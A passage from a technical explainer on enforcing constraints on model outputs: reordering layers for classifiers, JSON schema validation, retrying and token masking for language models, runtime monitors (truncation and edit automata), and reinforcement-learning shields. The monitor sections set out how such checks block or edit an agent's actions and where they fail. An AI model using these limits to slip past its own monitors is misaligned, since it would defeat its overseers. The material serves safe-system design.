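Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the model's top class on top whenever some permitted order puts it there. This is stronger than ordinary transparency because it also covers outputs that break a rule. The layer therefore never turns a right prediction into a wrong one, provided that for every input some permitted order has the correct class on top. A fixed dummy order doesn't guarantee this. For example, an order that always put "strong left" first would satisfy the rule about approaching aircraft, but it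 would be wrong whenever a different turn was correct.

The guarantee covers one set of scores at a time, but ACAS Xu combines several. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the scores over the situations the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the advisory with the highest average. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, both with an aircraft approaching head-on. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 90, "weak left" 100 and "weak right" 0. In the second, the scores for the two turns are swapped. "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score in either situation, so the layer changes nothing. But "clear of conflict" averages 90 and each weak turn only 50, so if the strong turns score low too, the system advises the pilotless aircraft to stay on course. A judge would have to check the averages to prevent this.

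### Accuracy and added time in the tests

The layer left accuracy unchanged in all of these tests:

| Test | Accuracy before and after | Added time per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 networks that broke rules | 100% | 0.26 ms | under 8 times |
| Predicting vehicle collisions | 99.9% | about 0.5 ms | under 3 times |
| CIFAR-100 images, small network | unchanged | 0.77 ms | about 12 times |
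| CIFAR-100 images, larger network | unchanged | 0.82 ms | about 6 times |

The 100% score for ACAS Xu is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks' training data is not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network and treated each network's own predictions as correct, which guaranteed the original networks a score of 100%. None of the test inputs broke a rule in a way that required changing the top class, although such inputs exist. The test shows that the layer preserved these predictions, but it does not measure how well they match the original table. A rival method, which penalises rule violations during training, also made all 36 networks safe, but their average score fell to 94.4%.

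In the vehicle test, each of 500 rules required the same prediction throughout a small region around a chosen input. The original network provably satisfied 328 of the rules, the rival method 481, and the layer all 500. Again, no test input broke a rule.

The image test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The rules required the five highest scores to come from the same group as the prediction, and the original network broke them on about 98% of inputs. The layer corrected every case without losing accuracy, because these rules never require changing the top class. A filter that replaced the same share of outputs with a constant dummy would have lost nearly all the correct predictions.

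The added time depends mainly on the number of classes and hardly at all on the size of the network. The multiples in the table are large because the networks are fast. The same layer would increase a slower network's running time by a smaller proportion.

### Layers for several limits at once

Many networks return several numbers that must satisfy limits together, such as a robot's speed and turning rate. If the limits are fixed linear equations, projection takes two matrix multiplications, and *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) describes the added computation as negligible compared with the network's own. Inequalities are harder because the layer must also compute which ones affect each output.

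*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of linear inequalities, which may change with the input. Its layer releases an output unchanged if it meets the limits. Otherwise, the layer goes through combinations of limits and, for each one, finds a point where those limits hold exactly. It discards the points that violate another limit and releases the remaining point closest to the original output. A second network, trained alongside the first, can shift these points along the boundaries. When it does, the released point may not be the nearest approved one, so the no-loss proof doesn't cover it.

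In a small curve-fitting test, a network with the layer had an average squared error of 0.0020 on the training points, compared with 0.0045 for a network that was only penalized for violations. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.0032 and 0.0057, too large to establish that the layer improved accuracy. Processing the 400 test inputs took 4.90 ms with the layer and 2.94 ms without it.

The second test required five numbers that minimise a formula while obeying five inequalities and three equations. The network with the penalty processed 1,000 inputs in 1.17 ms but violated every equation. The network with the layer had no violations, and its average value of the formula was much closer to that of a conventional solver. It took 1,298 ms, about 1,100 times as long as the network with the penalty, while the solver took 25.7 seconds. Each equation counts as two inequalities, so the layer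 has eleven limits and 1,023 combinations to try. A version that tries fewer combinations gave the same results in 714 ms.

An older layer, *HardNet* (2024), uses a single formula instead of a search and took only 1.76 ms. But the formula assumes that the limits are independent and not too numerous. The limits in this test did not meet those conditions, and HardNet's outputs violated 99.98% of the equations. Such a guarantee is useful only if someone checks that its assumptions hold for the task.

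*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer that replaces the network's output with the nearest point within the limits. It works for any convex limits and finds the point by improving an approximation step by step. On problems with 100 variables, the network and layer together took a median of 5.6 ms, compared with 33 ms for a conventional solver. With 1,000 variables, the times were 6.3 ms and 10.2 seconds. Because the layer stops after a fixed number of steps, its outputs satisfy limits stated as equations but may slightly violate those stated as inequalities. Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 0.001. A judge without that tolerance would disapprove of some outputs, so an operator who needs strict limits would have to make the layer's inequalities slightly tighter than the real ones and check the result.

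*CG4AI* (2026) objects that projection requires solving a new problem for every input. Its method instead builds a weighted combination of models that meets the constraints during training, so prediction requires no extra work.

*HardNet++* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that adding the constraints only after training can push outputs away from the best value because the network never learned to allow for the correction. This is compatible with the no-loss proof, which measures distance from a known truth. Many of these networks have no known truth to match and instead minimise an objective function, which can be high at the nearest permitted output.

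Zhao and colleagues saw this with a simulated robot driving around obstacles to a goal. When they added the layer to an already trained network, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. When they trained the network with the layer, the robot got close to the goal without a collision. They also scored each network on distance from the goal and steering effort, with lower scores being better. The network trained with the layer scored about twice as high as the network with the penalty, but the score doesn't count collisions, and the network with the penalty hit an obstacle. Leino and colleagues, however, found no clear benefit from training with their reordering layer.

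### When the constraint excludes the truth

If someone sets the cat detector's upper limit to 0.9 by mistake and the network returns 0.98 for a clear cat, the clip lowers the output to 0.9 and raises the error from 0.02 to 0.1. In general, if the nearest approved output is a distance δ from the correct one, every released output is wrong by at least δ. Projection onto a convex set never moves two points farther apart, so it adds at most δ to the error, which is small when the limit is only slightly wrong.

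*Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for models that assign probabilities to whole sequences. The error from using the wrong set of permitted sequences is small if the unconstrained model gives little probability to the sequences that the set wrongly includes or leaves out.

A wrong rule can make the layer replace a correct class prediction with a wrong one. For example, one ACAS Xu rule permits only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" as the top advisory under certain conditions. If "strong right" were correct for one of those inputs, the layer would still replace it with a permitted advisory. Leino and colleagues give the rule priority in such conflicts. Improving the network would not help, because the layer would change even a perfect network's answer wherever the rule forbids the right one.

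A constraint that is too loose does not reduce accuracy under projection, but it leads to false approvals. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees cover only the specified limits, and that these may leave out a hazard.

Developers can check for overly strict constraints by running the judge on answers they know to be correct. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports such a test for a model of a distillation process, whose nine outputs must satisfy four linear equations. The simulated data satisfied them to within about 10^−9. If a known answer fails by much more than rounding error, either the constraint or the answer is wrong.

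## Valid structured text from language models, by retrying or by masking tokens

Programs often need a language model's answer in a form they can read directly. A common choice is JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. Suppose the pharmacy's label printer accepts only JSON, so the model has to turn "1 tab po qd" into this:

```
{"tablets": 1, "frequency": "once daily"}
```

A schema is a machine-readable list of rules for such text. The pharmacy's schema requires a whole number of tablets and a frequency from a fixed list. It also accepts `{"error": "ask a pharmacist"}`, which serves as the dummy output. The judge is a validator, a program that checks the text against the schema. The validator is exact, always finishes and takes far less time than the model. The two-case proof therefore applies, so the printer never receives text that breaks the schema.

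The guarantee covers form but not content. If the model writes 10 tablets where the doctor wrote 1, the output still passes validation. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from text and from transcripts of images and meetings. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid JSON 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answers. Part of the gap comes from differences in wording, because the scoring is strict ("United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American"). The best model on each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on meetings.

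### Retrying before releasing the dummy

The simplest design checks one answer and releases the error object if that answer fails. Another design retries after each failure, up to k attempts in total, and releases the error object only if all k answers fail.

Let a now stand for the probability that the validator approves a single answer, or draw. If the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − a)^k, which is the dummy's share of the released outputs. The system makes draw number j only if the previous j − 1 draws failed, which has probability (1 − a)^(j − 1). Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of draws:

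1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)^(k − 1) = (1 − (1 − a)^k) / a

With a = 0.8, a single draw leaves 20% of customers with the error object. Allowing up to three draws reduces that to 0.8%. Requests then take 1.24 draws on average, so the average time for the model and the judge rises by 24%. The increase is larger for the slowest requests. If all draws take equally long, 16% of customers wait for two draws and 4% for three, so the 95th percentile doubles and the 99th triples.

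Retrying needs some randomness in the model, because a model that always picks its most probable next token will usually return the same invalid text every time. An average pass rate of 80% can also include notes that almost never pass. If half the notes always pass and the other half pass 60% of the time, three draws leave 3.2% dummies, four times the figure above. If a fifth of the notes never pass and the rest always do, the dummy's share stays at 20% however many draws the pharmacy makes.

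Real failures cluster in this way. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks and found that the same failures recurred when the sampling settings changed. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a financial schema with 369 fields. All 42 attempts were invalid, so retrying would probably have multiplied the computation for little or no gain.

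### Retries also release more wrong answers

Suppose that 1% of draws are bad but the judge approves them. Each draw adds a 1% chance of releasing a bad answer, so allowing up to three draws raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 1% × 1.24 = 1.24%. The share of good outputs rises from 79% to almost 98%, because retries replace most dummies with answers. Excluding dummies, 1.25% of released answers are bad for every value of k.

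Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that programs approved on later draws are more likely to be wrong. They had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and approved the programs that passed its short tests. A longer set of tests then showed which approved programs were wrong. The easy tasks passed within a few draws, so later draws went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. If all tasks were alike, every draw would have the same odds, and an operator who found one draw worthwhile would want as many as time allowed. Instead, when the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free.

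Some of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy even with unlimited retries, because their approved programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. These models are now old, but newer ones also have a ceiling, because on any one task retrying does not change the proportion of correct programs among those the judge approves.

A schema validator is a judge of this fallible kind whenever people care about the values as well as the form.

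### How masking works, step by step

Another design prevents invalid text from appearing in the first place. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding, or token masking, changes how the system picks from these probabilities:

1. A parser reads the text so far and finds the tokens that can still lead to text the schema accepts.
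2. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. It picks a token from what remains and adds it to the text.
4. It repeats these steps until it picks the end marker, which the parser allows only when the text is complete and valid.

For example, after `{"tablets": `, the model might give a 70% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin the text `"1"`, and only 20% to the digit 1. The schema requires a number, so the parser blocks the quotation mark. Chavan saw two models write prices on a receipt as text in this way, and masking corrected every value.

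*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this method and notes that it needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which services such as OpenAI's did not give customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since built masking into their services, and customers supply the schema with the request.

### How masking shifts the choice between valid answers

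In the note "1 tab po qid", "qid" means four times a day. The schema's list of frequencies includes "four times daily" and "every 8 hours", but not "every 6 hours". Suppose the model writes "every 6 hours" 60% of the time, "four times daily" 39% and "every 8 hours" 1%.

With masking, the model begins with "every" 61% of the time, since a valid answer begins that way. The parser then blocks "6", and the only frequency left is "every 8 hours", which gives the patient too few tablets. The three designs compare as follows:

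| Design | Correct label | Wrong label | Error object | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge once | 39% | 1% | 60% | 1 |
| Up to three draws | 76.4% | 2.0% | 21.6% | 1.96 |
| Masking | 39% | 61% | 0% | 1 |

Retrying keeps the relative probabilities of the model's valid answers, which here are 39 to 1 in favour of the right one. Masking changes these odds because the parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how probable that ending is under the model.

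*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1, which makes 17 strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the result for a model that assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings. Each valid string should then have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 0 can only be followed by more zeros. So 00000 comes out half of the time, and each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

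Park and colleagues also prompted a real model, Mixtral, for a string that ends in 1. Its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time without the grammar but only 30% with masking, because it often began with 0, after which the mask allowed only 00000.

The correct method would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without masking, would go on to finish with valid text. In the 32-string example, this chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the 1/17. Masking in effect treats every nonzero chance as 1. Computing these chances exactly is intractable for a real language model because they depend on every possible continuation.

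Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier samples and prove that the estimates converge. Convergence can be slow, and on some problems 2,000 samples brought little improvement. On one programming problem their method gave 1,588 correct answers in 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking, but on another it gave 69, compared with 363 for masking.

Later work has looked for corrections that need less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that approaches a target distribution through repeated random revisions. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) allows some distortion to reduce resampling.

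However, masking never makes a valid text less probable, because step 2 divides the allowed probabilities by their sum, which is at most 1. In the table above, the correct label stays at 39%, and masking turns only the error objects into wrong labels. If the model always picks its most probable token and would have produced valid text without the mask, masking leaves that text unchanged. So if invalid text counts as wrong, an exact mask cannot lower a model's accuracy on the same prompt, although that accuracy can be much lower than with retrying.

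### Text that runs out of room

Masking ensures that a valid ending always exists, but not that the model reaches it before the limit on its length. Suppose the schema also has a free-text field for advice, and the limit cuts the answer off here:

```
{"tablets": 1, "frequency": "once daily", "advice": "Take with
```

The mask allowed every token because a closing quotation mark and bracket could still have followed. The result is not valid JSON, so the printer cannot read it.

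A parser could track the shortest valid ending and force it when the remaining tokens are barely enough. That would keep the output valid but might cut the advice short or fill required fields with values chosen only because they are short. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that long lists cause similar trouble, because a model that is low on tokens cannot skip the fields that the schema requires. It is safer to run the validator on the finished text as well and release the error object if the text fails.

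### Speed

Masking adds work because the software has to find the allowed tokens at every step, and it may first have to compile the schema into a form that the parser can use. Finding the allowed tokens is awkward because tokens don't match the units of the grammar. For example, a single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a colon and a space. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) tries to reduce the work in both stages by computing beforehand which combinations of grammar units the vocabulary can produce.

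Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, compared masking programs on about 10,000 schemas from real software. These are their median times for schemas that describe function calls, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column adds up the time for an answer of 100 tokens:

| Software | Time to first token | Time per later token | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms | 1.6 s |
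| Guidance | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms | 0.9 s |
| llama.cpp | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms | 3.2 s |
| Outlines | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms | 6.7 s |

Guidance is faster than the model alone because it doesn't run the model where the schema leaves no choice. For instance, once the pharmacy's model has committed to a label, the software can write `"tablets": ` itself. Geng and colleagues publish their benchmark under Guidance's GitHub account, so an independent comparison would be useful. Most of the delay before Outlines' first token comes from compiling the schema, which a service needs to do only once if it keeps the result.

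Chavan more recently measured smaller delays. Another program, XGrammar, compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed four of the five models by 1.6 to 3.7%. Outlines still took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds to compile each schema, depending on the model, and then slowed four of the models by 9 to 13%. At these speeds, masking takes less time than retrying when a fifth of draws fail.

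### Schemas that the software cannot enforce

The guarantee also depends on the software supporting every rule in the schema. Geng and colleagues measured the share of schemas for which each program produced valid output:

| Software | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
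| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI's service | 89% | 12% | 9% |

The OpenAI row isn't strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran its own model and the other rows use a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The failures also have different causes. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but its output was valid for all the schemas it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid output for about two fifths of those. Outlines often ran out of time.

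A parser can allow invalid text or block valid text. In an official suite of tests covering 45 features of the schema language, XGrammar allowed some invalid text for 38 features and Guidance for one. Such errors are another reason to run the validator at the end. The validator cannot detect when the parser has blocked valid text, however, because the model never outputs that text.

Support was still incomplete a year later. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 extractions with the providers' built-in masking, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Of the 30 lost, 26 were for a résumé schema that all three providers refused to process. The models had produced valid outputs for that schema in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only part of the prompt. An operator could fall back on retrying for schemas that a provider rejects.

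### Effects on task accuracy

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats damage a model's reasoning, and Will Kurt replied that poor prompts and schemas explained the losses. Geng and colleagues reused the disputed tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that masking helped slightly or made no difference. On school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the software. Their schema put a field for reasoning before the field for the answer.

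Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three smaller models with a schema that left room only for the answer. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Language models often need to write out intermediate steps to solve a problem, which this schema prevented. Many of the correct answers without masking were in the wrong format, so for a program that can only read valid JSON, accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

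In another of Ray's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. All 200 entries were valid both with and without masking, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% without masking to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. An exact mask could hardly have caused this, because it blocks almost nothing when the model almost always writes valid text. The software may have enforced something stricter than the schema, such as a fixed order of fields, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. Ray also found that one model's accuracy changed with the software that ran it, and concludes that the effect depends on the whole system rather than on the model alone.

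The same reasoning applies to a loss that Ferguson and colleagues report. On credit agreements, GPT-5's output was always valid without masking, but its score fell from 86.9% to 70.0% with masking. They suggest that following the grammar takes up some of the model's capacity. However, the parser keeps the output to the grammar, and the experiment also moved the schema out of the prompt, which could itself affect the answers. On research papers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 6.2% to 51.0% with masking.

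Chavan's small models also gained accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with XGrammar, and no model lost more than 0.001. Most of these tasks involve copying or arranging information, so they require less reasoning than Ray's. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also found that masking helped a small model more than a large one when the constraint suited the task.

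Some of Chavan's gains did not reflect useful output, though. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without masking, and its output was still valid under the schema. The Llama model requested both and received a full score, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the format afterwards. In a small trial with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, all of them valid. A schema with a field for reasoning gave 36.5%, and the answer-only schema gave 26.8%. The extra reasoning takes time, so the pharmacy would have to weigh the longer wait against fewer errors.

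## Monitors that stop or edit a program's actions

A JSON parser accepts or rejects each token based on the text before it. Programs that control machines or handle private data need the same kind of check, because an action that is harmless alone may be harmful after another one. Since about 2000, security researchers have studied how to filter sequences of actions.

### Two valves

Suppose a program controls two valves, A and B, on a water tank. It may open either one, but a pipe would burst if both were open at once. The program issues three commands: open A, open B, close A.

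A judge that receives one command at a time approves all three, and the pipe bursts after the second. Such a judge could prevent the accident only by never letting the program open one of the valves. A monitor with a small memory can prevent it without that restriction, because the history of the run in effect becomes part of the judge's input. The monitor records whether both valves are closed, only A is open or only B is open, and it blocks "open B" while A is open.

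### Stopping the program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a rule. It describes each monitor as an automaton, which is a set of states and the transitions between them. If the current state has no transition for the program's next step, the monitor stops the program. Later authors call these monitors truncation automata. In the valve example, a truncation automaton lets the program open A and stops it at "open B".

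Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor enforcing this rule needs two states, one for before the program first reads a file and one for after. An AI agent under this rule could email a doctor or read patient records, but not send an email after reading a record.

Schneider adds in a footnote that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one is not materially different from stopping the program. An output-masking filter with a memory therefore closely resembles his monitors.

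He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by some definite step, after which no continuation can put things right. The proof rests on what the monitor can observe:

- It observes only the current run, so the rule must be about single runs. "The outputs reveal nothing about the password" is a different kind of rule, because it depends on what the program would have done with another password.
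- It cannot observe the future. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

"Every request is eventually answered" is not a safety property. However long a request has gone unanswered, the answer could still come, and stopping the program would prevent it, so there is no step at which the monitor should intervene.

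"Every request is answered within a minute" is a safety property, since the rule is definitely broken once a request has gone unanswered for a minute. But stopping the program doesn't enforce this rule either, because time keeps passing and a stopped program can't answer the request. Schneider notes that monitors of his kind can't enforce some safety properties.

### Suppressing, inserting and delaying

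Stopping the program also leaves valve A open with nothing to close it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can change the sequence of actions and let the program continue. A suppression automaton can drop actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. Each prevents the accident in its own way:

| Monitor | Commands that reach the valves |
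|---|---|
| Judge of single commands | open A, open B, close A |
| Truncation | open A |
| Suppression | open A, close A |
| Insertion | open A, close A, open B, close A |
| Edit | open A, close A, open B |

The suppression automaton drops "open B", so the program may then wait for water that never flows through B. The insertion automaton closes A just before B opens, and the program's own "close A" then has no effect. The edit automaton holds back "open B" until the program has closed A, then releases it.

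Because it can delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Schneider mentions a rule that no customer should pay for a service without receiving it. A payment breaks this rule only if the delivery never comes, so a truncation automaton has no definite point at which to stop the program. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the seller delivers and then release both. It can enforce "every request is eventually answered" in the same way, if it can hold back the request. The method is also sound for a rule that every opened valve must later close, but it is useless there because the monitor would hold "open A" until it received "close A", and hardly any water would flow.

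The rule about the valves doesn't determine which of these repairs is best. Cassar objects that anyone who writes an edit automaton by hand has to work out the repair as well as the rule. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, separate the two tasks. A person writes the rule as a logical formula, and an algorithm builds a suppression monitor from it. Aceto and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct for a class of safety formulas. In one example, a server must answer each request before accepting another, so the monitor suppresses any further request until the server has answered.

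### How far a monitor may alter a bad run

Schneider recognised that a monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking every action. For tools that rewrite a program before it runs, he required the new program to be equivalent to the original except where it stops a violation. Under Ligatti and colleagues' definition of enforcement, the rule must hold and valid runs must keep their meaning. These two requirements became known as soundness and transparency.

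Transparency, however, protects only runs that obey the rule throughout. If the program tries once to open both valves, a monitor could from then on ignore every command and open and close valve A at random, and it would still be sound and transparent. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* argues for a stronger condition, under which a suppression monitor may remove only the actions that break the rule.

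Bielova and Massacci proposed that a monitor should be predictable, meaning people can tell in advance how many changes it will make to correct a bad run. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu consider this unworkable when malware causes the bad actions, because malware may do anything.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, instead apply transparency at every step. If the program's next action is acceptable after everything the monitor has released so far, the monitor must release it unchanged. They give an example with two signals that must never occur together, which works equally well with valves:

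| Step | Program's setting | Monitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A open | A open |
| 2 | A and B open | A open |
| 3 | B open | B open |

Under the older condition, the monitor could have kept A open and B closed at step 3, because the run already contained a violation. The new condition forbids this but still leaves a choice at step 2, where opening only A, only B or neither would satisfy the rule. Pinisetty and colleagues' algorithm picks one of the permitted settings at random, although an engineer can fix the choice in advance. The choice could matter a great deal if one valve fills the tank and the other drains it.

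### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Ligatti and colleagues' strongest results assume that the monitor can hold back any action for any length of time. They acknowledge that this is often impossible. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email until the reply shows whether the program should have sent it.

Basin (2012) and his co-authors therefore distinguished between actions that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* extends this to four kinds:

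- The monitor can both insert and suppress some actions, such as opening a file.
- It can insert a delay, but cannot remove one that has already happened.
- It can suppress an email, but may be unable to write one itself.
- It can only observe the rest.

Suppose workers can also open valve B by hand, and the monitor can detect that B is open but cannot hold it shut. If a worker opens B while A is open, the monitor can close A only after both have been open for a moment. To guarantee that both are never open at once, it would have to keep A closed all the time. The paper proves that if a monitor can only observe, the only rule it can enforce is one that permits everything.

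### Enforcing several rules at once

Schneider shows that several truncation automata running together enforce all their rules, since any one can stop the program and stopping it never breaks another safety property. A security team can therefore write a separate monitor for each rule.

When several monitors edit a program's commands, one monitor's edit can break a rule that another enforces. Suppose a second rule requires valve A to stay open for at least a minute once it has opened, and each monitor drops any command that breaks its own rule. The program opens A, closes it after ten seconds and then opens B. The first monitor passes all three commands, because A closes before B opens. The second monitor then drops "close A" because A has been open for only ten seconds, and both valves end up open. If the commands went through the monitors in the opposite order, A would still be open when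 the first monitor received "open B", so it would drop that command.

Lanotte and colleagues cite a proof by Pinisetty and Tripakis that separate monitors cannot always be combined, whether they run one after another or side by side. Monitors can be combined for some classes of rules, including safety properties, but Pinisetty and Tripakis's monitors delay actions. Both valve rules are safety properties, so this positive result evidently doesn't extend to monitors that drop one command and pass the next.

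Engineers can instead build a single monitor for all the rules. In Lanotte and colleagues' method, the time needed to build it grows at most in proportion to *p* × *m*^(*k*+1), where *p* is the number of possible actions, *m* is the size of the combined rule and *k* is the number of times "and" joins two parts of it. If *m* is 50, the first "and" raises the bound from 50*p* to 2,500*p*. The engineers do this work once, before the monitor runs.

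Some rules become impossible to satisfy together after a certain point. Suppose A must stay open for at least a minute but must never be open for more than 30 seconds. Opening A breaks neither rule, but 30 seconds later the monitor can neither close A nor leave it open without breaking one. Pinisetty and colleagues' monitors may neither stop the program nor delay it, so they need an acceptable step in every situation they allow to arise, just as a masked system always needs an approved dummy.

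They solve this by forbidding any situation from which every next step breaks a rule, and repeating this until no such situations remain. Here the procedure works backwards from the half-minute mark until it forbids opening A at all. If it also forbids the starting situation, no monitor of this kind can enforce the rules.

### Tests on a water plant and a pacemaker

Lanotte and colleagues tested edit automata on a simulated water treatment plant with three tanks. Each tank has a controller, a small industrial computer that works in short cycles. In each cycle it reads the sensors, calculates a response and sends commands to pumps and valves. The edit automata ran as monitors on separate chips between the controllers and the plant. If malware makes a controller issue wrong commands, the monitor suppresses them until the end of the cycle and inserts a safe sequence instead. The paper proves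 that the monitors are sound and transparent, and that under stated conditions they never leave a controller stuck.

One of the five attacks in the test kept rapidly opening and closing a valve, which would eventually wear it out. Every command was legitimate, and the water in the second tank stayed at a normal level. The monitor prevented the damage with a rule that the valve could not both open and close within the same 10 seconds.

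Another attack showed that a monitor's protection depends on the choice of rule. The malware stopped the first controller from closing the valve that feeds the second tank. The controller's monitor enforced its rule correctly, but the rule covered only the pumps, and the second tank overflowed. The researchers then added a rule that the controller must close the valve in the same cycle as any request to close it, and the overflow stopped.

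Lanotte and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, because the chips ran at 1 MHz while the controllers completed only 100 to 1,000 cycles per second. They put the network delay at 100 microseconds. That is 1% of a cycle for the slowest controllers and 10% for the fastest, so the margin depends on the plant. Rules that span more cycles also need more hardware. A rule spanning 1,000 cycles used up to 5% of the chip's resources, and one spanning 10,000 used 13%.

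The proofs assume that a controller finishes its work in less than half the time allowed for a cycle, which leaves the monitor enough time to insert a complete safe sequence. Lanotte and colleagues also warn that noisy measurements in a real plant could make a healthy controller look compromised. The monitor would then replace correct commands. The simulation did not test this kind of false rejection.

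Pinisetty and colleagues measured running time on a small 1 GHz processor. Their largest test combined a pacemaker program with a model of a faulty heart, and the monitor stopped the pacemaker from sending pulses to the upper and lower chambers at the same time. Each step took 9.2 microseconds without the monitor and 10.3 with it, an increase of 12%. For seven smaller programs with one to three rules each, the increase was between 14% and 39%. The monitor never added much more than a microsecond, so these percentages are high mostly because the programs themselves took so little time.

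## Shields that replace a learning agent's unsafe actions

The controllers in the water plant run programs that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward.

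An agent usually discovers that an action is dangerous by trying it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes preventing this with a shield, a program placed between the agent and its environment. The shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, both during training and afterwards. Like an edit automaton, it takes earlier steps into account, but it also uses a model of how the environment might respond.

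### Braking before the last possible point

An agent's action changes the situation in which it must act next, so a shield has to keep the agent in situations from which a safe action will always be available. The pharmacy's filter needs only an approved output for each note, because the label for one note has no effect on the next.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a train that must not pass a certain point on the track. In the paper's simulation, the agent chooses once a second whether to accelerate or brake, both at 4 m/s². A train moving at speed v and braking at rate B needs v²/(2B) metres to stop.

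Suppose the train is 200 metres from the point, moving at 30 metres per second, and the agent always chooses to accelerate. A short-sighted judge disapproves only if the train would pass the point within the next second:

| Seconds | Metres left | Speed (m/s) | Metres needed to stop | Can full braking still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 30 | 112.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 168 | 34 | 144.5 | Yes |
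| 2 | 132 | 38 | 180.5 | No |
| 3 | 92 | 42 | 220.5 | No |
| 4 | 48 | 46 | 264.5 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 312.5 | No |

This judge approves all five accelerations, even though after two seconds it is already too late for the train to stop before the point. After the fifth, the train is at the point and moving at 50 metres per second. Braking and accelerating would both take it past the point, so the judge has no dummy action left to approve.

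A shield approves acceleration only if the train could still stop after another second of it. If A is the rate of acceleration and T is the time between decisions, the test is:

metres left ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

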